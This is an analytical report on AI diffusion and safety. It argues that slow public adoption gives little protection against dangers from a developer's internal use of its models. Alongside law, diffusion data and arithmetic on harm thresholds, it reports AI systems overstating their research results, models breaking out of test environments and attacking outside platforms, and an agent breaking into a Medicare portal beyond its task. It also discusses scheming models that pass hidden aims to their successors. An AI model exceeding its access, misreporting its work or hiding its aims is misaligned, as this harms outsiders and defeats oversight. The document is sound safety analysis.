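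Anthropic's safety policy sets a formal threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which is met when capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its filing, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets the METR report to mean that it already has. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold by then. In the same month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) put none of the models at the company's own "High" level for self-improvement.

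### What models still do badly

METR also measures the time horizon of public models, which is the length of task a model completes half of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the time horizon on mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase a year. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. They still fail half of the tasks of that length, and a computer could check the answers to all of them.

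Models did much worse where success was a matter of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on problems with checkable answers by rewarding it for correct ones, but this is hard for questions such as which line of research to pursue.

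Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, tried a more direct test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a method of training AI, and compared the results with a recently published human method that the models had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models came closer to matching the human method, but they had already seen it, so they were not really inventing it.

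This evidence comes from only one method and two models, but other results are consistent with it. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a research contest between models that had no internet access. Some models were much better than others at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results, but every winning idea resembled one already in the literature.

Anthropic's own tests are more encouraging for Claude, with large qualifications. In one, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, with about $18,000 spent on computing, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the solution did not carry over cleanly to full-size models. In another test, Claude suggested a better next step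 than a human researcher in 64% of 129 cases. Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher was about to go wrong, so this does not mean that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's staff.

These results are compatible with METR's estimate that progress has doubled. Anthropic argues that most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is very good at this. New ideas on the scale of the transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. The main question is how far the routine work can go before it needs another such idea, and nobody has a good way to measure this. Outsiders can usually test only released models, which may be months behind those the companies' own researchers use.

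### Danger before release

Most safety testing happens just before a company releases a model to the public. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that this approach is right for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. The approach works less well for a powerful AI model, because the model can harm the public while it is still inside the company.

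METR gives three ways an AI model could cause harm before its release. Somebody could steal the model by copying its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. An employee could use it for private or ideological reasons. The model could also pursue aims that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company. A test just before release cannot stop employees from misusing the model earlier, and it comes too late to catch bad behaviour during training.

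The argument about theft is the strongest because it assumes nothing unusual about AI. A company can switch off a product or tell its staff to stop using a model, but somebody could steal the weights at any time after training. For this reason, METR notes that training is much harder to undo than public or internal use.

Stix and colleagues concentrate on how one model can influence the next. If a company uses AI to write training code, choose data and check for safety problems, a model with hidden aims could pass them on to its successors. Stix and colleagues call this scheming. The company might not notice, particularly if it had replaced some of its safety researchers with the same model. The model would also have access to more computing power than any customer would give it.

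This scenario is hypothetical, and it requires a model that can hide its aims from people who are looking for them. But models have already done damage during tests, and that damage did not depend on customers using them. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that some models have broken out of their test environments and attacked outside platforms such as Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

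Stix and colleagues also warn of a concentration of power. Recursive self-improvement could let the leading company pull away from its competitors, and a small group could gain great economic or political influence before legislators knew that the models existed. METR adds that people cannot prepare for abilities they have not heard about. People who know that AI can produce convincing fake photographs, for example, can at least be more suspicious of the ones they see.

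### Will automated research be gradual?

The main reply is that automation will come in steps and that each step will meet another bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor take roughly this view, and Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' failures on METR's open-ended tasks did not surprise him. Even a model that writes perfect code would need chips from factories and electricity from power stations, and it could not cut a month-long training run to a day.

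In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, an AI researcher and well-known sceptic of rapid takeoff, gives about a 20% chance that AI research will speed itself up enough to produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040. The two men agreed that the world needs a plan for rapid takeoff.

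The evidence from 2026 weakens the reply but doesn't refute it. Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version, so outsiders have to take METR's finding largely on trust. The estimate that progress doubled also covers only one year and mostly tasks with clear answers. If the easier improvements run out, progress could stay at twice the old rate or fall back.

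A gradual acceleration would give people more time to respond, but that time would not come from adoption friction. The company is already using its model, and the limit is how fast it can build a better one. A slow pace also would not prevent theft or misuse by an employee, because both depend on what the existing model can do.

### What the law says about internal use

In 2025 Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed or proposed AI laws in the United States and the European Union. In most of them, the word "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release, and some definitions explicitly included internal use.

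California's later SB 53 defines deployment more narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, so a company does not have to publish the law's deployment report for a model it uses only internally. The law covers internal use separately. A large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from its own use of its models, such as a model evading human oversight. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. If, outside a test, a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, and this materially increases the risk of catastrophe, the developer must report it within 15 days.

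New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at about the same time, also requires an independent audit of large developers every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit should give outsiders a better chance of noticing if a company ignores its own plan.

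The EU's AI Act mostly applies once a company places a model on the European market, and it exempts research and development before that point. According to its preamble, the rules should generally not cover a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others. But the preamble also says that models with "systemic risk", the most powerful category, should always be subject to the relevant rules. A company and a regulator could therefore disagree about whether the Act covers a powerful model that the company never sold.

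None of the three state laws requires a company to get permission or wait before using a new model internally. They mostly require companies to write down what they intend to do and to report when something goes badly wrong. California's DMV requires far more of driverless taxi companies.

### Friction on purpose

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced it had paused the general release of new frontier (most advanced) models so that safety and security could keep up. The pause lasts until the company's filters against misuse improve. It comes from Amodei's (2026) essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which rejects a full stop to AI development but argues for going more slowly. Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

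A pause in release does not stop the company's own staff from using the model. The filters are meant to block dangerous requests from customers, and employees can keep working while engineers improve them. Anthropic's charts, for example, give separate dates for when its staff got access to a model called Mythos Preview and for its later release. A long pause could speed up internal research, since chips that would have served customers could be used for experiments.

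Anthropic therefore added a separate rule for internal use. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. Its staff can still use the new model for other work, including safety research, and can continue their capabilities research with the previous one.

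The offered 14-day wait is about an eighth of the time METR's time horizon currently takes to double. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the offer hopelessly inadequate and compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. If six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability, as Häggström supposes for the sake of argument, the waits would add up to 84 days.

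Amodei proposes a longer wait, required by law, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. During the wait, no company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models, and a qualified government agency could extend it. The rule is meant to distinguish using AI for routine programming, which companies have done for years, from letting each model build the next with no human involvement. Amodei also wants companies to assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or use it internally, and he wants the government to be able to block internal use that puts the public at unacceptable risk.

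The AI Futures Project has estimated what these waits would achieve, using the model in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. The estimates are medians and are very uncertain.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

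The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. The second delay is larger because several generations of models would each have to wait. Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer period. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and an agreement with China.

The advantage of this kind of wait over ordinary friction is that the people who impose it know when it starts and can plan how to use it. Its weakness is that a company can drop a voluntary wait as soon as a competitor catches up, whereas the videophone was expensive whether or not anyone wanted it to be. A law would remove that temptation within one country if someone could check that companies obeyed it, but from outside, research with the new model looks the same as research with the old one. Amodei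 therefore proposes placing independent evaluators inside each company, with roughly the same access as an employee.

Even a perfectly enforced wait would limit only one use of the model. An employee could still misuse the model during the weeks of waiting, and a thief could copy its weights from the day training ended.

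## When friction delays a working technology, and for how long

Adoption of video calling, supersonic flight, personal aircraft and nuclear power stayed far below forecasts for decades. Driverless cars have been open to the public for only about six years and language models for about four, so nobody knows yet how long their delays will last.

| Technology | Main friction | Length of delay | Who could block it | Did costs keep falling? | What ended the delay or keeps it going |
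|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video calling | Price, then habit and too few other users | 50 years from launch to weekly use by most British online adults | Nobody, though each call needed a willing partner | Yes, almost to zero | Home broadband and free software, then the 2020 lockdowns |
| Supersonic passenger flight | Running costs and noise | 50 years since Concorde's first passengers, and continuing | The FAA and governments along each route | No | High fuel use and the overland ban |
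| Personal aircraft | Price, training, danger and liability | About 80 years since the post-war boom, and continuing | Certifiers, and courts indirectly | No, prices rose | Too many obstacles for one reform to remove |
| Civil nuclear power | Construction costs and changing safety rules | Still far below the capacity forecast for 2000 | Regulators, courts, governments and voters | Not in the US; they halved in China, then levelled off | High costs, except where a state pays and keeps its rules stable |
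| Driverless cars | Permits, mapping and the cost of each car | Six years so far | State regulators | No good public figures | A good safety record speeds growth, and failures on freeways slow it |
| Language models at work | Unwritten knowledge, reorganisation and liability | Four years so far | Employers and professional regulators | Yes, for a given level of ability | Workers often start without waiting for their employers |

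Video calling is the only one of the four older technologies whose costs kept falling, and the only one that became an ordinary part of life. Four cases are too few to prove much, but there is good reason to expect this pattern, because a falling price lets people try a product at little risk. That brings in more users and makes habit, as well as cost, less of an obstacle. Language models are also getting cheaper, which Concorde never did.

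Long delays can also happen without a regulator. No official could forbid video calls, yet their spread was delayed for about as long as the ban on supersonic flight over the United States has lasted.

### Five conditions for a long delay

The cases suggest that a working technology is more likely to stall if:

- it is only modestly better than a good substitute
- each added user costs a lot
- it depends on shared infrastructure or on other users
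- it visibly harms bystanders
- a few authorities can refuse it.

The evidence is strongest that friction delays a technology when it has only a modest advantage over the alternatives. All four older technologies had a good substitute when they stalled. The US Navy's use of reactors is close to a controlled comparison, because the same buyer, under the same safety rules, kept them in submarines but gave them up in cruisers.

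*The Shock of the Old*, a history of technology based on what people used rather than what they invented, argues that nearly every technology has alternatives. It includes a photograph of a farmer in Washington State in 1941 driving a combine harvester pulled by twenty mules, about 25 years after tractors had begun to replace mules in some areas. So the size of a new technology's advantage over its alternatives matters more than whether alternatives exist.

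The cost per user was also high in all four cases, at least at first, but high cost seems to delay adoption for long only when the technology's advantage is modest. People bought cars even though they were expensive too.

Cars also don't fit the conditions about infrastructure and bystanders, since they needed roads and filling stations and killed pedestrians from the start. The internet needed both infrastructure and other users, yet it reached most countries within a few years, probably because it could run over existing telephone lines. Infrastructure therefore causes a long delay mainly when somebody has to build it from scratch.

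Visible harm and a few powerful authorities seem to delay a technology most when they occur together, as with the ban on supersonic flight. Neither is necessary for a long delay, since the videophone took fifty years to spread without either.

### When the rest of the system is not ready

In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor (2016; Rahul Kapoor, not Sayash Kapoor) tested the conditions about substitutes and infrastructure on cases they had not selected for failure. They studied all ten new generations of lithography equipment, the machines that print circuits onto silicon chips, that went on sale between 1972 and 2009. At launch, every generation could print finer detail than its predecessor, and customers knew this and wanted it. Some generations took over the market quickly, others did so slowly, and three never did.

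Performance could not explain the difference, since every new machine was better. Adner and Kapoor instead asked two questions about each generation. One was whether the other things a chipmaker needed, such as the light-sensitive coating on the silicon, were ready for the new machine. The other was whether the old machine could still improve. Their theory makes four predictions:

| | Old technology has little room to improve | Old technology can still improve a lot |
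|---|---|---|
| Everything else is ready | Fast replacement | Gradual replacement after a long period of competition |
| Something important is missing | A long wait, then fast replacement | The slowest replacement, if it happens at all |

They report strong support for these predictions, although ten cases from one industry are a small test. Some of these delays were also not purely adoption friction, because a missing coating is partly an unsolved engineering problem.

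AI in ordinary offices probably belongs in the bottom left of this table. The missing parts are reorganised procedures and written records of what experienced staff know. The old technology is people working without AI, who are unlikely to become much faster. If that is right, slow adoption now is weak evidence of slow adoption later, because most of the change would come soon after organisations had adapted.

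### Electric factories

The electrification of American factories followed roughly this pattern. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that owners waited so long because most already had serviceable plants built around water or steam power, and replacing them early did not pay. Many owners added a few electric motors to the old system, each turning a shaft that drove a group of machines. This "group drive" saved some energy but left the building much as it was.

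The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could be lighter and on one floor, with the machines in the order of the work. A manager could rearrange one department without stopping the rest. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) similarly concludes that electricity mattered less for the energy it saved than for the extra output factories got from their workers and equipment.

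Three changes then came close together. The real price of electricity from regional utilities fell substantially after 1914–17. The end of mass immigration from Europe helped raise real industrial wages to 50–70% above their level a decade before. And the investment boom of the 1920s paid for new factories that owners could design around electric motors. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year in that decade, after growing by less than 1% a year for about thirty years.

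Factory electrification is good evidence that a delay caused by a technology's surroundings can end quickly, but it is a poor guide to how long AI's delay will last. A factory owner had to wait until a building was worth replacing, whereas a firm can change its software and procedures much sooner. Even during the surge of the 1920s, the odds that a unit of factory power was electric rose by about 15% a year. The odds that an American firm used AI rose by about 60% in the year to November 2026. The first figure is based on horsepower and the second on firms, but the gap between them is large.

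The comparison also suggests that companies that start with AI may organise their work around it long before established ones do, because new firms have no old procedures to protect.

### How AI meets the conditions

| Condition | Public deployment | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Modest advantage over a good substitute | Partly present. Workers say an hour of use saves about 21 minutes, though some programming jobs go many times faster. | Absent. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. |
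| High cost per added user | Absent. A new chatbot user needs no new device and little computing power. | Partly present. Staff pay no fee, but heavy use takes chips from customers and experiments. |
| Dependence on shared infrastructure or other users | Partly present. The internet already exists, but organisations still have to reorganise. | Absent. A developer controls its own computers and code, and one employee can benefit alone. |
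| Visible harm to bystanders | Partly present. A driverless crash is obvious, but bad advice often leaves no trace. | Partly present. Models under test have attacked outside websites, but outsiders see little else. |
| A few authorities able to refuse | Partly present. Employers and regulators can forbid particular uses, but many workers don't ask. | Absent. State laws in California, New York and Illinois require plans and reports, not permission. |

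These marks are judgements, and the ones for public deployment are averages over very different products. A driverless taxi meets most of the conditions for delay and a chatbot meets few, which fits the faster spread of chatbots. Adding up the marks would be a mistake, because the conditions are not equally important and one strong obstacle can be enough to delay a technology.

Internal deployment lacks the condition with the best evidence behind it, since AI already gives its developers a large advantage. That judgement is weakest for new ideas, where models still do much worse than human researchers. But this is a technical limit, and it will last only until somebody builds a better model.

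Even without an outside authority, a company's own managers can limit how they use a model, as Anthropic's did with their 14-day wait. But they are less reliable than a regulator because they have the most to gain from using it.

### Why a list of failures cannot give a probability

A list of technologies that stalled cannot show how often technologies with a good substitute stall, because that also depends on how many of the successes had one. Suppose that 1,000 new technologies work, that 50 of them stall for decades, and that 40 of those 50 had a good substitute. If 400 of the 950 successes also had a good substitute, then 40 of the 440 technologies with one stalled, or 9%. If only 40 of the successes had one, the figure is 40 of 80, or 50%.

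Few people have tried to count both. Linch (2021), in *What are examples of technologies which would be a big deal*, asked readers of an online forum how often people had developed a technology that would have mattered a great deal but never became cheap enough to spread. Linch's example was turning other metals into gold, which physicists can do but which takes far too much energy to be worthwhile. Readers suggested other cases, such as trips to the Moon, but none estimated how often this happens. One reader cited a figure of 2–10% for the share of patents that earn enough to be worth maintaining, but that is not the rate we need, because an inventor can patent something without building it, and most patents would not matter much even if people used them.

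*The Shock of the Old* points out that most inventions are never used, but histories usually cover the ones that later became important. A list of famous successes is therefore as misleading as a list of famous failures.

The lithography study avoids both problems within one industry, because it includes every new generation that went on sale. Three of the ten never took over the market. These ten are not a random sample of all technologies, so they are weak evidence about AI. Even with a random sample of ten, the true share that never take over could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

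Forecasts of when a technology will spread are often too early. Rahul Kapoor said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that industry plans expected new lithography technologies to reach wide use in three to five years, but that more often than not they took twice as long, and many never succeeded. A technology that misses its first forecast by a few years has therefore not necessarily stalled.

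### How long technologies take to reach a country

Economists have better data on how long countries take to adopt successful technologies. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention.

They had to infer most of the dates, because few countries recorded when they started using steamships or telephones. The method, which Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft sets out in detail, relies on the shape of growth. Use of a new technology tends to grow very fast at first and then more steadily. After allowing for national income and a constant trend, the model says that the logarithm of use in year *t* rises with

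ln(*t* − *T*)

where *T* is the year the technology arrived. The slope of this curve is proportional to 1/(*t* − *T*), so this part of growth is ten times as fast five years after arrival as it is after fifty. A curve that is still flattening quickly therefore implies a recent arrival, even if the records begin later.

Comin and Hobijn date steam and motor ships from an American patent of 1788. They estimate that the technology arrived in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959, a lag of 25 years for the United States and 171 for Nigeria. They left out about a third of all their estimates because these were too imprecise or plainly wrong, for example putting a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention.

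Newer technologies arrived sooner after their invention. In the draft, the average lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented, and the trend was about the same before and after 1950. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also found that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones.

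*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years.

| Technology | Year of invention used | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
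| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Part of this shortening comes from how researchers date inventions. Fink and colleagues date solar power from the first silicon cell, which was far too expensive for ordinary electricity supply, but they date 4G from its first commercial service. They also measure 4G by how many people live within range of a network, whether or not they use it. The table therefore exaggerates the trend, though the trend is probably real, since the internet also spread much faster than the telephone.

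The trend is also hard to project. Fink and colleagues' fitted line for the richest countries gives a typical lag of about 23 years for a technology invented in 1900 and 12 years for one invented in 2000. Their line for developing countries falls faster and crosses the line for rich countries at about 1980. Taken literally, this would mean that poorer countries now get new technologies first, which is unlikely.

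### Applying these averages to AI

The averages of 41 and 45 years are not estimates of how much time slow adoption will give AI safety. Both include very old technologies and very poor countries, whereas a danger from AI could begin in whichever country adopts it first. Both also leave out technologies that never spread widely, such as Concorde, so they understate the delay for a randomly chosen working technology.

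Arrival lags measure how long a technology takes to reach a country, which is much shorter than the time until most people there use it. For language models this first stage is nearly over. According to Fink and colleagues, the United States accounted for more than 70% of global traffic to generative AI at launch, but only about 25% a month later. By mid-2023 ChatGPT had roughly 500 million users a month. The remaining delay is in how intensively people and firms use AI, and arrival lags are weak evidence about that.

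Past technologies give some reason to expect this second stage to be slower. On average, developing economies used a technology only about 53% as intensively as advanced ones, even after it arrived. Mobile networks were an exception, with little or no gap, and language models resemble them in reaching people through phones they already own. But network coverage is a poor measure of intensity, as explained above, so the comparison is only weak evidence that language models will also be an exception.

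Estimates of how long friction delays a working technology can depend heavily on which technology is used for comparison. Flying cars have worked since at least 1950 and are still extremely rare. Speech recognition took almost sixty years to get from a Bell Labs machine that recognised spoken digits in 1952 to Apple's Siri in 2011, but most of that delay was technical. Early systems made too many mistakes to be useful, and people adopted the technology quickly once it was accurate enough.

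The atomic bomb had almost no delay. Scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the United States developed the bomb in secret and used it three weeks after the first test in July 1945. The government that built the bomb was its own customer, as the US Navy was with its reactors. A developer that uses its own unreleased model is in a similar position, although a company's research is less urgent than a world war. The bomb is therefore a better guide than the flying car to how soon internal use will follow a new capability.

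## Which AI dangers wait for wide adoption

The same friction in adoption leaves much more time for safety work on some dangers than on others. The amount depends on the danger's adoption threshold, which is the share of potential users who must adopt a technology before the harm can occur.

### The arithmetic of a threshold

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the share of potential users who have adopted an AI system *t* years after its release is

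*s*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

This is the S-shaped curve of the standard diffusion model. Here *m* is the number of years until half of potential users have adopted the system, and *k* controls how steeply the curve rises. Rearranging gives the time at which adoption reaches a threshold *θ*:

*t* = *m* − (1/*k*) × ln((1 − *θ*)/*θ*)

If *k* is 0.4 and *m* is 15, adoption reaches 1% after about 3.5 years and 50% after 15. If extra friction doubles both times, *k* halves to 0.2 and *m* doubles to 30.

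| Threshold for the harm | Years until the harm is possible | With double the friction | Safety time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of potential users | 15 | 30 | 15 years |
| 10% | 9.5 | 19 | 9.5 years |
| 1% | 3.5 | 7 | 3.5 years |
| The developer's own use | 0 | 0 | None |

On both curves, about 0.25% of potential users adopt the system immediately. So a harm that requires adoption by less than that share is possible from the day of release, however slowly everyone else adopts.

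The formula also treats all users as alike, so it probably underestimates crime. Someone who wants to hack into a bank has more reason to try a new model than the average office worker does, and won't wait for an employer's approval. The first 1% of users may therefore include far more than 1% of the attackers.

### Sorting the dangers

| Danger | Who has to adopt AI first | Delay from slow adoption |
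|---|---|---|
| Mass job loss | Employers of a large share of workers | Long |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Much of the economy and government | Long, unless governments adopt early |
| Accidents in critical services | Operators in one sector, or a single large operator | Varies by sector |
| Cyberattacks and other misuse | A few people | Short |
| Theft of a model, or loss of control inside a developer | Only the developer | None |

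Job loss grows roughly in proportion to adoption. If firms that adopt AI need a fifth fewer staff, 10% of jobs disappear when those firms employ half of all workers, but only 0.2% when they employ 1%. Particular occupations can lose jobs much sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that copywriters and translators had already lost a substantial number of jobs.

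AI researchers have also expected a long gap between capability and full automation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2023 survey whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires people to put the machines to work, was 2116. The 69-year gap is weak evidence of the delay's length, because the previous year's survey had put full automation 48 years later. Mass unemployment could also come long before full automation.

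The gradual loss of human influence is harder to measure. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises a version in which AI systems replace people as workers and decision-makers, produce much of the culture, and help run a state with little democratic participation. In this version, institutions slowly stop serving human interests without any machine seizing power.

Jedlička objects that such scenarios include feedback that worsens the danger but none that limits it. People who are losing their jobs or influence would probably organise against AI, as opponents of nuclear power did. The criticism is fair, and it strengthens the case that slow adoption helps here, because opponents would have years to organise. But Jedlička also argues that the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause serious social conflict, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on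 a sound bank, and this harm would not require any particular level of adoption.

People may also lose political influence at a lower level of AI adoption than it seems. The AI Futures Project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The US federal government employs fewer than one in fifty American workers, so officials could come to depend on AI for their decisions while the national adoption rate is still low.

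In critical services, the danger depends on how widely a technology is used within the sector, rather than among the public. Automated high-speed trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Few members of the public had such software, but it handled a large part of the trading. Regulators then introduced new trading curbs, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite as evidence that regulators can respond to new dangers. They add that AI in aviation has had to meet existing safety standards. Safety rules like these are probably the most useful kind of friction, because they are strictest where mistakes are most dangerous. They would help less if one company ran a service that everyone depended on, such as a regional electricity grid, because that company could decide alone to use AI throughout the service.

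Slow adoption greatly reduces the risk of misuse only while hardly anyone has a model. This differs from a pattern Korzekwa noticed in earlier technologies, whose risks grew with the amount people built. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has 300 million potential users and that one in a million would carry out a serious attack with a new model. At 1% adoption, the 3 million users would include an average of three attackers, so the chance of at least one attack is 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. Halving the number of users reduces the chance only to 78%, and at 0.1% adoption it is still 26%.

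These differences affect when governments should act. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends basing workforce policy on observed effects, such as job losses, and safety and security measures on what models can do. That seems right, because a government can watch the employment statistics and still have time to help most of the people affected, but it will be too late if it waits for wide adoption before preparing for cyberattacks.

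### HAWK: one researcher and one model

In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a method for producing digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. HAWK's designers intended it to resist future quantum computers. It was a candidate for an official US standard and had survived two years of expert review. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, one researcher working with the model Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys.

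That loss is much bigger than it sounds, because cryptographers usually measure key strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work. Going from 128 bits to 64, for example, would divide that work by about 18 billion billion.

The project took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. That is too much for a casual vandal but well within the means of a criminal gang or a small company, although either would also need someone who understood the subject. The result did not depend on how many other people used Claude, because a discovery of this kind needs only one capable user.

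The HAWK case is evidence of what a single user can do, but it is not an example of harm, since nobody had deployed the scheme and its designers withdrew it the next day. It also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that giving defenders powerful AI often helps them more than it helps attackers, because defenders can search their own systems for weaknesses and fix them first.

The slow adoption of HAWK, not of AI, protected people here. Years of review before standardisation meant that no bank or government had to replace anything. If the same researcher had found a similar weakness in a scheme already in use worldwide, withdrawing it would have taken much longer than a day, and an attacker who found it first could have kept quiet.

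### The Medicare portal: no customers needed

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into an online statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, it retrieved both public and non-public information from the Medicare portal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

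The agent reached a foreign government's computers before anyone had adopted it in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) places the incident "during internal training and evaluation". This was earlier than even internal deployment, because the agent was not yet doing productive work for OpenAI. Information Age reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models.

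The direct damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told the Australian government that it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. This is OpenAI's own account, but the company had described the breach to the agency in some detail. The incident shows that an internal model can harm outsiders without any public adoption, though not that it could cause a catastrophe.

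Detecting and reporting the breach took longer than the breach itself. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it a day and a half later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the incident, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

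*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports further cases involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the new incidents as critical, but took months to discover or disclose them. By mid-October it had published 19 cases, most from May or June.

### Does adoption filter out unsafe systems?

Narayanan and Kapoor have a reply that does not depend on a high threshold. They argue that organisations will not give an AI system power over important decisions until it has performed reliably in less important ones, so dangerous systems would fail before gaining that power. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order too literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

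Much of this is true for products that customers choose. Driverless cars went through something similar. A hospital that tries a diagnostic tool on old records can reject it before any patient is hurt.

The AI Futures Project replies that real companies are less careful. In July 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, led it to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours. Its owners took it down briefly, and after it returned, millions of people kept asking it factual questions. The incident shows that a developer can skip an obvious test on a product with a huge audience, and that a public failure may not drive many users away. It doesn't show that nobody tests systems before giving them serious responsibility, such as control of a power station.

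The Medicare breach is a harder case for the argument. The agent was researching medical spending, the kind of minor job in which a system is supposed to prove itself. It did its damage during the trial, because its internet access let it do far more than the job required. Starting a system in a minor role therefore limits the harm only if its access is limited too.

The failure also did not lead to the immediate shutdown that Narayanan and Kapoor expect in their paperclip example. OpenAI took almost two months to document what had happened. Trials filter out a bad system only if somebody checks the results, and a company that performs billions of runs cannot read them all.

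Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that OpenAI ignored their advice. They recommend that developers give a system only the access it needs, monitor it as it works, and install automatic cut-offs for when something goes wrong. These measures might well have prevented the breach. But this answer supports their recommendations more than their forecast that organisations will mostly adopt such controls because badly controlled AI makes no business sense.

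Their own account of past industries suggests why the forecast may fail inside AI companies. They say firms neglected safety in mining, meatpacking and steamboats when much of the harm fell on other people, and that regulation ended this neglect by making the firms pay for the harm. When an internal agent breaks into somebody else's computer, most of the immediate harm also falls on outsiders. By this reasoning, internal use needs similar outside pressure, which so far consists mainly of requirements to publish plans and report incidents.

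### Defences outside the model

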